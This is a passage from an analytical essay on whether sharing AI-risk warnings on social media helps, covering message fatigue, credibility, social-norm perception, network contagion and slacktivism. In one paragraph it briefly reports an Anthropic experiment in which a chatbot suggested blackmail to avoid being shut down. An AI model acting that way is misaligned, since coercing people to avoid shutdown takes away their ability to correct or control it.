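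Comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't wouldn't help much either. Those who saw it were more likely to use X and to follow accounts that discuss AI, so the two groups probably differed beforehand. The thread and the press coverage also drew attention to each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

A campaign group could get a more reliable answer by asking a random half of its supporters to post about AI risk for a month and then surveying the contacts of both halves. The group would have to survey about 17,000 contacts for each half to have a good chance of detecting a change of 1.5 percentage points on an evenly split question, and more if contacts of the same person tend to think alike.

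## Audience fatigue and loss of credibility

If a nurse posted about AI risk every day for a month, some of her contacts might become more concerned. Others might tire of the subject or decide that she exaggerates. Fatigue comes mainly from how often she posts and loss of credibility from what she posts, so either could happen without the other.

### Four reasons to stop listening

*Examining the Relationship Between Message Repetition, Message Fatigue, Psychological Reactance* (Thomas, 2023) defines message fatigue, following So, Kim and Cohen (2017), as "being exhausted and bored by overexposure to similar, redundant messages". A contact with message fatigue has seen so many warnings about AI that she knows what to expect from the next one.

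Three other reactions are easy to mistake for audience fatigue. *Issue fatigue* is weariness with one subject, which Gurr and Metag (2023) trace to long exposure to news coverage of it. A contact could be tired of AI after a year of stories about chatbots and data centres, without having seen a single warning about extinction. *News avoidance* means turning away from news in general. *Reactance* is resistance to pressure. When people feel a message threatens their freedom to think or act as they like, they try to restore that freedom, for example by doing the opposite or attacking the sender.

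A contact with message fatigue would scroll past the nurse's warnings and perhaps mute her. Someone with issue fatigue might mute the word "AI" or press "not interested" on posts about it. A news avoider might unfollow newspapers or open the app less. A contact who feels pressured is the most likely to argue in the comments or unfollow the nurse in annoyance.

Someone who posts about AI risk would notice an argument in the comments, but probably not the people who mute her or scroll past. She may therefore mistakenly worry more about one angry comment than about twenty people who have stopped reading.

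*Message effects on psychological reactance* combines results from 33 studies and finds that language threatening people's freedom increases reactance (the urge to resist pressure), with a correlation of 0.20. So "You have to watch this" is more likely to provoke resistance than "this worried me, and I'd like to know what you think".

### Measuring fatigue

The questionnaire by So, Kim and Cohen covers four parts of message fatigue: feeling overexposed, finding the messages redundant, exhaustion and tedium. Researchers adapt the statements to their subject and ask people how much they agree. *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance* used "I am burned out from hearing that COVID-19 is a serious problem", and the average answer to its four statements was 4.2 out of 7. Replacing "COVID-19" with "AI" would give a usable question for the nurse's contacts.

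The researchers So, Kim and Cohen tested the scale on 412 people for messages about safe sex and 396 for messages about obesity. People who scored higher were more likely to avoid the messages and find them annoying. In the obesity study, they also paid less attention to a new message and argued against it more in their heads.

*Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) pooled 18 results from 24,236 people. People with more message fatigue tended to be less persuaded. The average correlation was −0.25, so differences in fatigue account for about 6% of the variation in how people respond. The results varied a great deal between studies, mostly for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

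The correlation doesn't show that fatigue caused the resistance, because people who already dislike a message may say they are tired of it. Thomas describes a 2018 study in which smokers reported more fatigue than non-smokers after the same number of anti-tobacco messages. If the nurse's brother-in-law says he is sick of hearing about AI risk, he may have thought it was nonsense from the start.

Following people over time hasn't settled whether seeing more messages makes them tired of the messages. *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes* (2026) surveyed American adults twice about vaccine messages. In the second survey, people who had seen more messages were more tired of them, as expected. But people who had seen more by the time of the first survey were less tired at the second. Only 305 of the 601 people answered again, and the most tired may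 have been the most likely to drop out.

Nearly all of this research is about health. *No more messages*, a systematic review of 35 studies up to the end of 2024, includes 13 on COVID-19 and only seven that used an experimental design. In one of the studies, too many messages from official sources increased fatigue, while messages from unofficial sources did not. This is mildly encouraging for the nurse, since a friend's post is an unofficial source.

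### How many people already avoid the news

Some of the nurse's contacts were tired of news before she posted anything. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan, lead author of the institute's annual survey of news audiences in 48 markets, says that 42% of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017 but barely changed in the past year. If the nurse's contacts matched the average, 126 of the 300 would sometimes or often avoid the news.

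Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*, lists the main reasons people gave for avoiding news in the 2025 edition. The most common was its effect on their mood (39%), followed by the amount of news (31%), too much coverage of war and conflict (30%) and too much about politics (29%). In a separate question put to everyone, 39% said in 2024 that the amount of news wore them out, up from 28% in 2019, according to Press Gazette's *News avoidance at record levels*.

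A video about human extinction is likely to put off people who avoid news because it depresses them. But these people are the least likely to have heard the warning elsewhere, and a friend's post can reach them while they browse social media. As the podcast's host points out, avoidance is partly an attitude, so someone who tells a survey that she avoids the news may still watch a video her cousin posts.

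None of these figures is about AI. No published survey seems to have asked people whether they are tired of AI news in general, or used the fatigue scale for warnings about AI risk. The nearest evidence is the response to 80,000 Hours' videos. Of the people who rated the *AI 2027* video, 97.3% liked it, though some commenters called it alarmist or too speculative. The second video had far fewer views, which could suggest fatigue, but viewers watched more of it on average (35% against 29%). These figures exclude people who saw the title and kept scrolling, and they are the group that matters most here.

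### What repetition does in experiments

Advertising researchers divide the effects of repetition into two phases. During *wear-in*, each exposure makes people more comfortable with a message or helps them understand it. During *wear-out*, further exposures mostly bore and irritate them. If both happen, a graph of liking or agreement against the number of exposures looks like an upside-down U.

The psychologists Cacioppo and Petty found this pattern in 1979. In two experiments, people heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row and then rated how far they agreed with it. Agreement rose with the first repetitions and then fell. However, people don't see the same post five times in a row on Facebook.

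In Thomas's experiment, 179 participants received a text message about breast cancer or HPV every day for four days.

Participants' fatigue rose with repetition, as did their tendency to react against the advice (reactance). But they also had to fill in a survey after every message, which could have added to their fatigue.

Other experiments found less fatigue. *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (2023) exposed people to threatening messages about climate change on seven consecutive days. Their fear and intention to act rose at first and levelled off at around six exposures, while the personal importance of the issue kept rising. The effects were small, but none of these measures had started to fall by the end of the week. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, showed people advertisements against distracted driving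 for nearly two weeks. The advertisements increased reactance but not fatigue, and left attitudes unchanged. Anger grew with each exposure.

The audience's existing views may explain some of the disagreement. So and Song, in *Two faces of message repetition*, repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change. Among people who were favourable to the message, repetition made the message easier to take in, reduced fatigue and increased persuasion. Among unfavourable people, it did the reverse. This suggests that the nurse's repeated posts would strengthen the concern of people who already share it and further annoy the sceptics. The result is less informative about her cousin, who has no view yet.

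Repetition can also make a claim seem truer to people who would normally reject it. Jiang, Newman and colleagues found this effect for climate-sceptic claims among people who endorse climate science (*New research finds that repetition increases belief in climate misinformation*). Repetition could have the same effect with warnings about AI, including inaccurate ones.

Any benefit from repeating a message may not last long. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one climate message with three among 2,588 people and followed them for up to ten weeks. The persuasive effect lasted longer with three messages than with one, but only in the short term.

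The experiments don't establish a safe number of posts, but they suggest that a handful of varied messages rarely does much harm, except among people who already dislike the message. The nurse would also need many posts to expose contacts as often as the experiments did. If each contact has a one-in-three chance of seeing any given post, the nurse would have to post about 18 times for the average contact to see six posts.

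### Ten posts from one friend, or one from each of ten

Most repetition experiments count how often people see a message. On social media it also matters who keeps sending it.

Suppose the nurse posts ten warnings in a month and her cousin sees each one unless she has muted the nurse. Suppose also that the chance of the cousin muting her is 1% after the first post, 2% after the second, and so on up to 10% after the tenth. By the end of the month, there is a 43% chance the cousin has muted her, and the cousin has seen 8.5 of the ten posts on average. Muting also hides the nurse's later posts, on AI or anything else.

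Now suppose ten friends post one warning each. If the cousin's annoyance depends on how often the same person raises the subject, each friend has only a 1% chance of being muted. The chance that she mutes at least one of them is just under 10%, and she still sees all ten posts.

She may instead be tiring of the subject, no matter who raises it. The risk that she mutes the poster then rises from 1% for the first friend to 10% for the tenth, and the chance of at least one mute is again 43%. But muting one friend doesn't hide the others' posts, so she still sees all ten warnings. The advantage disappears if she mutes the word "AI", which would hide posts from everybody.

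Ten friends also give the cousin less reason to think someone is campaigning at her. Thomas cites a 2013 study by Koch and Zerback, in which repetition led people to see a message as an attempt to persuade them, which provoked reactance and made the message less credible. Ten friends who paste the same paragraph from a campaign group might have the same effect.

The nurse can't arrange for nine other people to post, but after posting two or three times herself, she could ask one friend to share the next video. She also can't see how many warnings her contacts have seen elsewhere, and after the publicity of September 2026, her first post may be the twentieth warning her cousin has seen.

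### Credibility

Contacts who are tired of a warning may still believe it. But if they think the nurse has shared something misleading, they may trust her less the next time, even if she has posted only once. Losing that trust matters particularly because it is her main advantage over a stranger.

A critic of the *AI 2027* video argued that it should have told viewers how heavily the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. The critic added that other sceptics think the modelling choices largely determine the forecast, whatever data is used. The forecast also extends a disputed graph from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The critic also thought the video implied more agreement among experts than exists, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to human-level general AI, though opinion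 may have shifted since.

One reply is that the video tells a story about what could happen, and stopping for every objection would lose the audience. PauseAI's advice to leave out hedges unless someone asks for them rests on similar reasoning. The high approval rating doesn't refute the criticism, because viewers wouldn't notice the absence of a caveat they had never heard of. But the nurse can add the main caveat in one sentence: "This is one scenario, and many experts expect it to take much longer." She loses nothing by adding it, and it protects her if a contact looks the subject up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the whole species.

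Titles are another source of dispute. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got 10 million views.

Spartz defends the word by saying it came from a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper. So the title had a basis, but someone who reads only the title could easily think an AI had killed a person, when this was an experiment.

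The 10 million views don't prove that the word made the difference, either. Videos sometimes take off late for other reasons, and nobody tested the two titles against each other. The 80,000 Hours team did run such tests on its own titles and considered them crucial, but found that lurid wording didn't necessarily do better.

It is also unclear how long an alarming title damages trust. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes five experiments on headlines that open with words such as "Shocking!" Readers were sceptical at first but later became more inclined to believe the claim, apparently because they remembered it and forgot why they had doubted it. This might help the message but still hurt the nurse's credibility if her contacts remember who posted it.

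The most serious charge is that alarming rhetoric encourages violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed incendiary language from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

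A post about a book doesn't show that the book caused the attack. Tens of millions of Americans are concerned about extinction from AI, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Lehane's company has an obvious reason to fear for its staff, but it also has an interest in discrediting its critics. If the possibility of a violent reader were enough to rule out a warning, nobody could warn the public about any grave danger.

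The charge still has some merit. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified, and when a message reaches millions, one such reader is enough to cause harm. This is very unlikely in the nurse's case because she has only 30 viewers. She can reduce the risk further by choosing posts that explain the danger and suggest a lawful response, and by skipping those that portray named people as murderers.

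### When fatigue would outweigh the benefit

Fatigue can make the next post a bad idea long before it makes sharing as a whole harmful. Suppose the nurse's first three posts raise her contacts' concern by 3, 2 and 1 points, and every later post lowers it by 1. The total gain peaks at 6 after three posts, so she should stop there. But it doesn't return to zero until the ninth post, so she does net harm only if she posts a tenth time.

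Telling these situations apart would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to at least three groups: one that doesn't post, one that posts once in a month and one that posts ten times. If the ten-post group's contacts ended up less concerned than the one-post group's, ten posts would be too many. If they ended up less concerned than the no-post group's contacts, fatigue or lost trust would have outweighed the benefit of posting that often. There would be a case against an occasional share only if the one-post group's contacts also ended up less concerned than the no-post group's.

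The researchers would have to survey all the contacts, including those who had muted the sharer, since those people are the most likely to be fed up. A few weeks later, they should also show everyone a new warning, from the sharer for some and from a stranger for others. If both groups ignored it, the contacts would probably be tired of the subject. If contacts listened to the stranger but not to the sharer, they would have stopped listening to the sharer rather than lost interest in the subject.

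## Whether visible sharing changes what people think others believe

A contact who is too tired of AI warnings to watch another one may still notice who posted it. That can be enough for the post to influence her through social norms, if it corrects a low estimate of how many people around her are worried. Nobody seems to have tested this whole process with AI risk posts, but researchers have tested parts of it with climate videos, profile pictures and voting.

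### Beliefs that can change separately

The nurse's colleague, who has worried about AI for a year without telling anyone, believes the danger is real. She also has an estimate of how many people at work agree with her (a descriptive norm) and a guess about whether they would approve if she brought it up (an injunctive norm). She may also believe that more people worry about AI than did a year ago (a *dynamic norm*, or belief about how a group is changing).

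Any of these beliefs can change while the others stay the same. The colleague could learn that half the ward is worried and still expect an awkward silence if she mentions human extinction over lunch.

According to McDonald and Crandall (2015), group members first try to talk someone who breaks a norm back into line. If that fails and the norm matters to them, they lower her status or exclude her. Fear of this may do more to keep the colleague quiet than any estimate of how many others share her view. The nurse's post is good evidence that the nurse is worried, but weak evidence that the rest of the ward would welcome the subject. A few friendly replies would be better evidence of that.

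Beliefs about what others approve of may also carry over to new settings better than beliefs about what others do. *YouTube, Social Norms and Perceived Salience of Climate Change* (Spartz, Su and colleagues, 2015) recounts research on littering in which information about what other people did had less effect the further participants got from the original setting, while messages about what people approved of kept their effect elsewhere. If this applies to AI, someone who learns on Facebook that several friends are worried may be little more willing to bring it up at lunch with colleagues, unless she also learns that those friends are glad when someone raises it.

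Dynamic norms, which are messages that a behavior is becoming more common, could help a cause that few people talk about. Stanford News' *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing* reports on experiments by the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Greg Walton. In one, people queuing at a café read either that 30% of Americans try to eat less meat, or that 30% have started trying to in recent years. About a third of the second group ordered a meatless lunch, twice the rate in the first. Other teams haven't always reproduced the effect on meat eating, so its size is doubtful.

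The nurse could use the same idea by writing, if it is true, that she used to ignore the subject and that two people on her ward have since started talking about it. In YouGov's polls, concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, so whether "more and more people are worried" is true depends on the group.

### What people read into a post

In *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, Tankard and Paluck describe three sources from which people infer norms: individual behaviour, summaries of a group, and signals from institutions. The nurse's post is individual behaviour, an opinion poll is a group summary, and a hospital's statement about AI would be an institutional signal. People notice only some of this evidence, and the beliefs they form rarely match how others around them behave.

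*Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) compares these beliefs to hypotheses that people keep testing. A hotel guest who reads that most guests reuse their towels may notice whether her roommate hangs hers up, or see piles of used towels on the housekeeping cart. Similarly, a contact who sees the nurse's post may look for comments under it or ask someone at work what they think. The post is a single observation, and later ones may contradict it.

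The experiment most similar to sharing an AI video used a climate video on an imitation YouTube page. Spartz and colleagues showed 616 American students the same four-minute video. About half saw a count of 1,367,454 views beneath it, and the rest saw 723. Before and after watching, the students rated from 0 to 100 how important climate change was to most Americans and to themselves.

| Average rating of importance | With 1,367,454 views | With 723 views |
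|---|---|---|
| To most Americans | 42.5 before, 46.2 after | 43.3 before, 44.2 after |
| To the student | 59.0 before, 62.3 after | 54.2 before, 57.8 after |

The large count raised students' estimates of other people's concern by about three points more than the small one did. It made no detectable difference to their own concern, which went up by about the same amount in both groups. (There was no group without a video, so it isn't clear whether the video caused that rise.)

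Three points is a small effect, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oddly, students who remembered a large number of views didn't rate the issue as more important to other Americans. The count may have influenced people who didn't consciously register it, or a repeat of the experiment might not find the same effect. Spartz and colleagues think it makes sense that information about others would first change people's beliefs about others, and that changing people's own views might take a stronger or more frequent cue.

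The students saw how many strangers had watched a video, which is quite different from seeing that a friend had posted it. But a shared video often shows its view count too. Anyone who follows the nurse's link to the *AI 2027* video can see that millions of people have watched it. She therefore has some reason to share an already popular video if she wants to change what people think others believe, although an obscure one is a better choice for informing them.

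The nurse's caption can also work against her. Spartz and colleagues describe an experiment in which messages emphasising low election turnout motivated voters less than messages emphasising high turnout. Similarly, if she writes "Why is nobody talking about this?", her contacts may reasonably conclude that nobody is talking about it.

### What three million profile pictures show

In March 2013, as the US Supreme Court prepared to hear two cases on same-sex marriage, the Human Rights Campaign asked its Facebook followers to change their profile picture to an equals sign. About three million people did so within a week. In *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, State and Adamic studied how the number of a user's friends who had already changed their picture affected the odds that the user would do the same.

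The first friend multiplied a person's odds of changing their picture by about 2.2, and the second multiplied them again by about 1.6. Each further friend added less, and after about six the odds barely rose. Someone with five such friends had an estimated 6.6 times the odds of someone with none. If 0.5% of people with no such friends changed their picture (an invented figure), about 3.2% of people with five would.

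The typical woman who changed her picture to an equals sign had already seen eight friends do it, and the typical man had seen ten. People also tended to copy and paste chain-letter style posts only after several friends had. For three widely reshared photos of known rumours, people typically reshared after only one or two friends had. State and Adamic explain the difference by effort and social risk. A reshare takes one click, and the sharer may not feel that she is taking a side. Putting up an equals sign meant downloading the picture and uploading it again, and it risked a quarrel with friends who disagreed.

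A repost about AI risk takes as little effort as those photos, but it carries some of the same social risk as the equals sign. The state of public opinion is similar too. In a poll just before the campaign, 58% supported same-sex marriage and 36% opposed it, after the two sides had been roughly level three years earlier. State and Adamic suggest that many supporters hadn't realised how far opinion had moved. Someone who worries about AI in 2026 could easily be unaware of a similar shift.

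The chance that one more friend would persuade someone was lower among people who already had many friends with changed pictures. A simpler explanation than fatigue is that people who were easy to persuade had already changed their pictures after a few friends did, so those who held out after twenty were mostly people who never would. State and Adamic reproduced the rise and fall in a simulation by assuming that each extra friend makes a person more likely to change their picture and that people differ in how easily they are persuaded.

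### Influence, or friends who were alike beforehand

These figures don't necessarily show influence, because supporters of same-sex marriage tended to have friends who also supported it. Many would have changed their pictures at around the same time even without seeing each other do it. Of the users who had seen a friend's equals sign, 12.5% of those who called themselves "very liberal" adopted it, compared with 0.8% of conservatives. State and Adamic adjusted for politics, religion, age and many other differences, but acknowledge that they could not fully separate influence from similarity.

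*Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes this as a general problem for studies that only observe people. It cites an attempt by Aral and colleagues to reduce the problem for one app, where similarity between friends accounted for at least half of adoptions. Nobody knows the equivalent fraction for the equals sign, so the factor of 6.6 probably overstates influence, perhaps by a lot.

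An experiment can avoid the problem by choosing at random who sees what. Bond, Fariss and colleagues ran such an experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of adult users who visited the site saw a "social message" encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 1% saw the same message without the pictures, and another 1% saw no message.

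The team then checked many of the users against public voting records. People who saw the message with the faces of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, which is about one extra voter for every 256 people. The message without the faces had no detectable effect.

The friends of people who saw the message also voted more. Because chance had decided who saw it, similarity between friends can't explain this. Bond and colleagues found that the total effect through friends was larger than the direct effect, and that nearly all of it passed between close friends, who were likely to know each other face to face. Scientific American reported the team's overall estimate of 340,000 extra votes. (The 0.39 points applies only to users whom the team could match to voting records, so it doesn't scale up neatly to everyone on Facebook.)

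Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, ran another experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, even though an extra appeal usually achieves less in a presidential year, when voters already hear so many. According to *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), strong ties were again instrumental.

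These experiments are the best evidence that people act differently when they see what their friends do. But Facebook put its message at the top of the feed, with several friends' faces, on the one day when people could act on it, while the nurse's post appears on an ordinary day and shows only her face. Almost everyone also approves of voting, whereas someone who posts about human extinction may expect some contacts to roll their eyes. The experiments suggest that the nurse's post could prompt someone who is already worried to do something they have been meaning to do, such as writing to their representative, but they give much less reason to think it would persuade a sceptic.

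The importance of close friends also seems to conflict with another result. Prentice and Paluck cite a 2020 paper by Lee and Kronrod in which statements about what "everybody" thinks influenced beliefs about norms more when they came from acquaintances than from close friends or family. Both results can be true. If an old classmate says everyone is talking about AI, this suggests the worry has spread beyond the listener's circle. She learns little about the wider world from her best friend's decision to write a letter, but it may make her want to write one too.

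### Three posters among 300 contacts

Any conclusions people draw from what others post may be wrong. Most people who worry about AI never post about it, so the number who post is a poor guide to the number who worry.

In this example, all the figures are invented. Suppose that 2% of concerned people post about AI risk in a given month, and that a man sees three of his 300 contacts do so. If $k$ contacts post and a fraction $p$ of concerned people post, the best simple estimate of the number who are concerned is

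$$\frac{k}{p} = \frac{3}{0.02} = 150.$$

Half of his contacts are probably worried, but if he counts only the worried people he sees, he will put the figure at three in 300, or 1%.

Suppose the nurse is also one of his contacts, and she becomes the fourth person to post. If he understood how rarely people post, he would raise his estimate by 50 people, from 150 to 200. If he counted only the people who post, he would raise it from 1% to 1.3%. The norm route depends on people allowing for those who don't post, and the climate experiment, in which a million views had a three-point effect, doesn't suggest that they do.

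Even a careful observer could badly misjudge how many of his contacts are concerned, because so few of them post. If 150 contacts are concerned and each has a 2% chance of posting, there is about a 5% chance that none of them posts and he sees no sign of concern. There is an 8% chance that six or more post, in which case he would conclude that everyone he knows is worried.

Campaigns also make the numbers harder to interpret. If a campaign group persuades twice as many concerned people to post, about six of the same 150 will do so. Someone who still assumes a 2% rate would estimate that all 300 contacts are concerned, twice the true number. People who count only the posters as concerned would still greatly underestimate the number, but by slightly less than before.

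One person who posts thirty times in a month can mislead people the other way. If the man scrolls quickly and doesn't notice names, he may feel as if thirty people, or 10% of his contacts, have raised the subject. Otherwise, he learns only that one person cares a great deal about it.

### Loud minorities

*Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a 2024 review by Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, argues that this kind of distortion is normal on social media because a small, unusual minority posts most of the content and everyone else mistakes it for public opinion. One of its examples is that 10% of American Twitter users wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics.

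People also misjudge how strongly posters feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted about politics how outraged they felt, then asked others to judge that outrage from the tweets. The readers consistently saw more outrage than the posters reported. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole group's outrage and to think the group more extreme.

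For AI risk, the two errors could occur together. The nurse's contacts may think that few people are worried about AI and that those few are frantic. That would be the worst combination for the norm route, because a quietly worried contact would feel both outnumbered and unlike the people who agree with her. A calm post from someone who mostly posts about her dog and her shifts could help correct both errors, while a month of furious posts would probably strengthen the impression that worried people are frantic.

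### Do people underestimate concern about AI?

In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2021) asked a large representative sample of Americans about their own behaviour and views on climate change, and about those of other Americans. Participants vastly underestimated how many others were trying to fight climate change and how many thought that people should. Telling participants the true figures made them more willing to give money to fight it, most of all those who were sceptical about the threat.

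This is good evidence that a better estimate of what others believe leads to action, which is the last step of the norm route. But the participants saw the survey results, which leave far less room for doubt than a single post, so this is no evidence that a friend's post would improve the estimate.

How much people misjudge others' concern about AI is unknown. Polls in 2025 and 2026 asked people how worried they were, but there seems to be no published study that also asked how worried they thought other people were. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned. If the nurse's contacts would guess 30%, they have a large error to correct, but if they would guess 75%, perhaps because they have seen the news, her post can't do much by changing what they think others believe.

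People might also overestimate how worried others are. A contact who had assumed that most of her friends were very worried about AI could become less willing to speak once she learned how mild their concern is. Spartz and colleagues mention a similar reaction among households that learned they used less energy than their neighbours and then began to use more. The effect nearly disappeared when researchers added a sign of approval for low energy use.

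Prentice and Paluck argue that reports comparing a household's energy use with that of its neighbours are effective because people have almost no other way to find out what their neighbours use. Worry about AI may be easy to misjudge for a similar reason, since people can't see each other's worries either. But they can ask, and what someone says in conversation is better evidence of their worries than anything in a feed.

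Prentice and Paluck also describe a study that used conversation in this way. Most students at a university had misgivings about heavy drinking but thought everyone else approved of it. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when people go along with a norm that few of them privately support. Schroeder and Prentice brought students together to discuss drinking on campus, so they could hear each other's doubts. Excessive drinking fell, particularly among students who were more open to social influence. If silence about AI works the same way, the nurse's post may have helped most by prompting the colleague to mention it at lunch, where six other people could say whether they worried too.

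### When a share gives little evidence

The nurse's cousin learns nothing from a private forward about what their other relatives think. If the nurse sends the message to the family group chat instead, all twelve members see it, and each knows that the other eleven have seen it.

Prentice and Paluck cite work by Arias in a Mexican community, where media changed attitudes and norms by changing what people believed about each other, rather than by persuading them individually. If every relative watched the nurse's video alone, each might still assume that the others would laugh at it. Now that so much sharing has moved into private messages, group chats may be where sharing has the best chance of changing norms this way, although researchers can't easily observe them.

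Public posts can also fail, most obviously when nobody responds. A contact who sees no likes or comments on the nurse's video may conclude that she is alone in worrying about AI. Students who saw a count of only 723 views didn't lower their estimate of other people's concern, but 723 views is still far more than none. The contact may also misread the silence, since the platform might have shown the post to only thirty people.

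A worried contact can fix this more easily than the nurse can. If four mutual friends like the post, later viewers will see five people who care, or who are at least willing to be seen agreeing. In the equals-sign data, people with five friends who had changed their profile picture had roughly three times the odds of changing their own as people with one such friend. Likes would have a smaller effect, because a like is a much weaker signal than a changed profile picture and the figure partly reflects similarity between friends. But someone who finds posting too daunting can still contribute by responding to a friend's post.

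Once the nurse's contacts see her as "the AI person", they expect her to post about AI, so another post doesn't change their estimate of how many people care. In the example with three posters, the count stays at three however often they post. It would rise to four if she persuaded a friend who had never mentioned AI to share something.

Ideally, that friend would be someone others already watch for cues. Prentice and Paluck describe an experiment in 56 schools in which researchers used maps of students' social networks to find those who got the most attention from their peers, then encouraged them to speak publicly against conflict. Other students changed their idea of what was normal at the school, and the schools recorded fewer conflicts. On a hospital ward, the right person might be a respected senior nurse with no special interest in technology.

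### Coxon's colleagues

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a clear case of someone making private worry about AI visible. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, the public underestimated how worried AI researchers were because the researchers sounded calmer than they felt.

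Within a day, some of Coxon's former colleagues had spoken up. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). The word "we" makes this a claim about a norm as well as his own opinion. The blogger paddo writes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate" and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Anyone who opened the thread could also see its huge view count.

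This was much stronger evidence of a norm than an ordinary share, because several named people from the same company agreed in public, at some risk to their standing. But it probably overstates how united the company was, because a researcher who thought Coxon was wrong had good reason to keep quiet that week. Not all of it was new, either. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon told Axios senior figures across the industry had already gone on record about the possibility of extinction.

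The case also shows how people can agree about a danger and still not act on it. Stanciuc describes the AI companies as trapped because, although everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, nobody thinks they can stop alone, since a less worried competitor would take the lead. Learning that a colleague shares your fear doesn't remove that problem, but it might make organising easier, and Coxon did urge researchers to "call for different conditions". Amodei's call for a slowdown followed that weekend, but it's impossible to say how much his colleagues' public agreement influenced it.

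The nurse's contacts mostly learned from Coxon's colleagues what experts believe, which may have changed their own opinion of the danger. They didn't learn whether people like themselves were worried. A post from the nurse shows them that someone like them is worried, even if she writes only that she read the thread and it frightened her.

### Does it help if contacts are alike?

Homophily weakens the information route but may strengthen the norm route, because people take their norms from groups they belong to or identify with, which psychologists call *reference groups*. Prentice and Paluck note that even when hotel guests decide whether to reuse towels, whether they copy other guests depends on who those guests are. A nurse who sees another nurse post about AI learns something about what nurses think, and may care more about that than about a stranger's opinion.

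But the effect of a post depends on what the contacts have in common. Contacts who share the nurse's job, town or family have reason to see her as someone like themselves, and most of them may not know how many others are worried. The Berkeley researcher's contacts are mostly worried about AI and all know this about each other, so his post would not change their estimate. In the same invented example, 39 of the nurse's 300 contacts are concerned. If her friends would have guessed five, learning of a few more could make a real difference to the 39, even though they are still a minority.

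A change of norm within one group also may not spread to the next. In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that behaviour spreads poorly through acquaintances when people take it up only after seeing several others do it. One acquaintance can bring news into a new circle, as Granovetter argued, but if people there will post only after seeing three friends do so, one acquaintance won't be enough.

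Suppose ten nurses on a ward post about AI risk. A ward clerk who is friends with six of them sees six posts and adds her own. Her brother, a bus driver, is friends with no one else on the ward, so he sees only hers. None of the other drivers has said anything about AI, so he has no reason to think that drivers worry about it.

The equals sign spread despite this obstacle partly because it started in many places at once. The Human Rights Campaign had nearly a million American followers on Facebook, in many social circles, and the press covered the equals sign while it was still spreading. About 58,000 people changed their pictures before any of their friends did. Among the bus drivers, someone would have to post about AI first, and the clerk's brother could then be the second.

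## Whether sharing leads to further action or takes its place

If the nurse's post gets her cousin to write to a representative, but the nurse then never writes the letter she had been planning, the campaign has gained no letters overall. Posting could also make her more likely to write her own letter.

### Two predictions about the sharer

Psychologists have reasons to expect that sharing could either lead to further action or take its place. One prediction, called *consistency*, is that a small public act makes a larger one more likely. A nurse who has told 300 people that she is worried about AI risk may come to see herself as someone who acts on the issue, and feel awkward about doing nothing more. Charities rely on this when they ask for a signature first and a donation later, a technique called *foot-in-the-door*.

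The other prediction is *substitution*. The post satisfies her wish to look like a caring person, so she has less reason to do anything harder. Critics of online activism call this slacktivism. It is a special case of *moral licensing*, in which people who have just done something good allow themselves to behave a little worse.

Even weak substitution could outweigh the benefit of a post. With ten outsiders among her viewers, the nurse needed about 25 posts to get one new person to act, so each post produces about 0.04 of an action. If her own letter counts the same as anyone else's, a post does net harm once it lowers her chance of writing by more than four percentage points. On the more generous first estimate, the limit is ten points. She could easily fail to notice a drop of either size.

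### Who is watching

*The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) argues that whether a small show of support leads to further action depends on whether other people see it. In one experiment, the researchers gave some people a poppy, the emblem of remembrance for dead soldiers, to wear publicly. Others got a poppy in an envelope, and a third group got nothing. When then asked to donate to veterans, the people with the hidden poppy gave the most. In the other experiments, people also helped more with a demanding task after a private show of support than after a public one.

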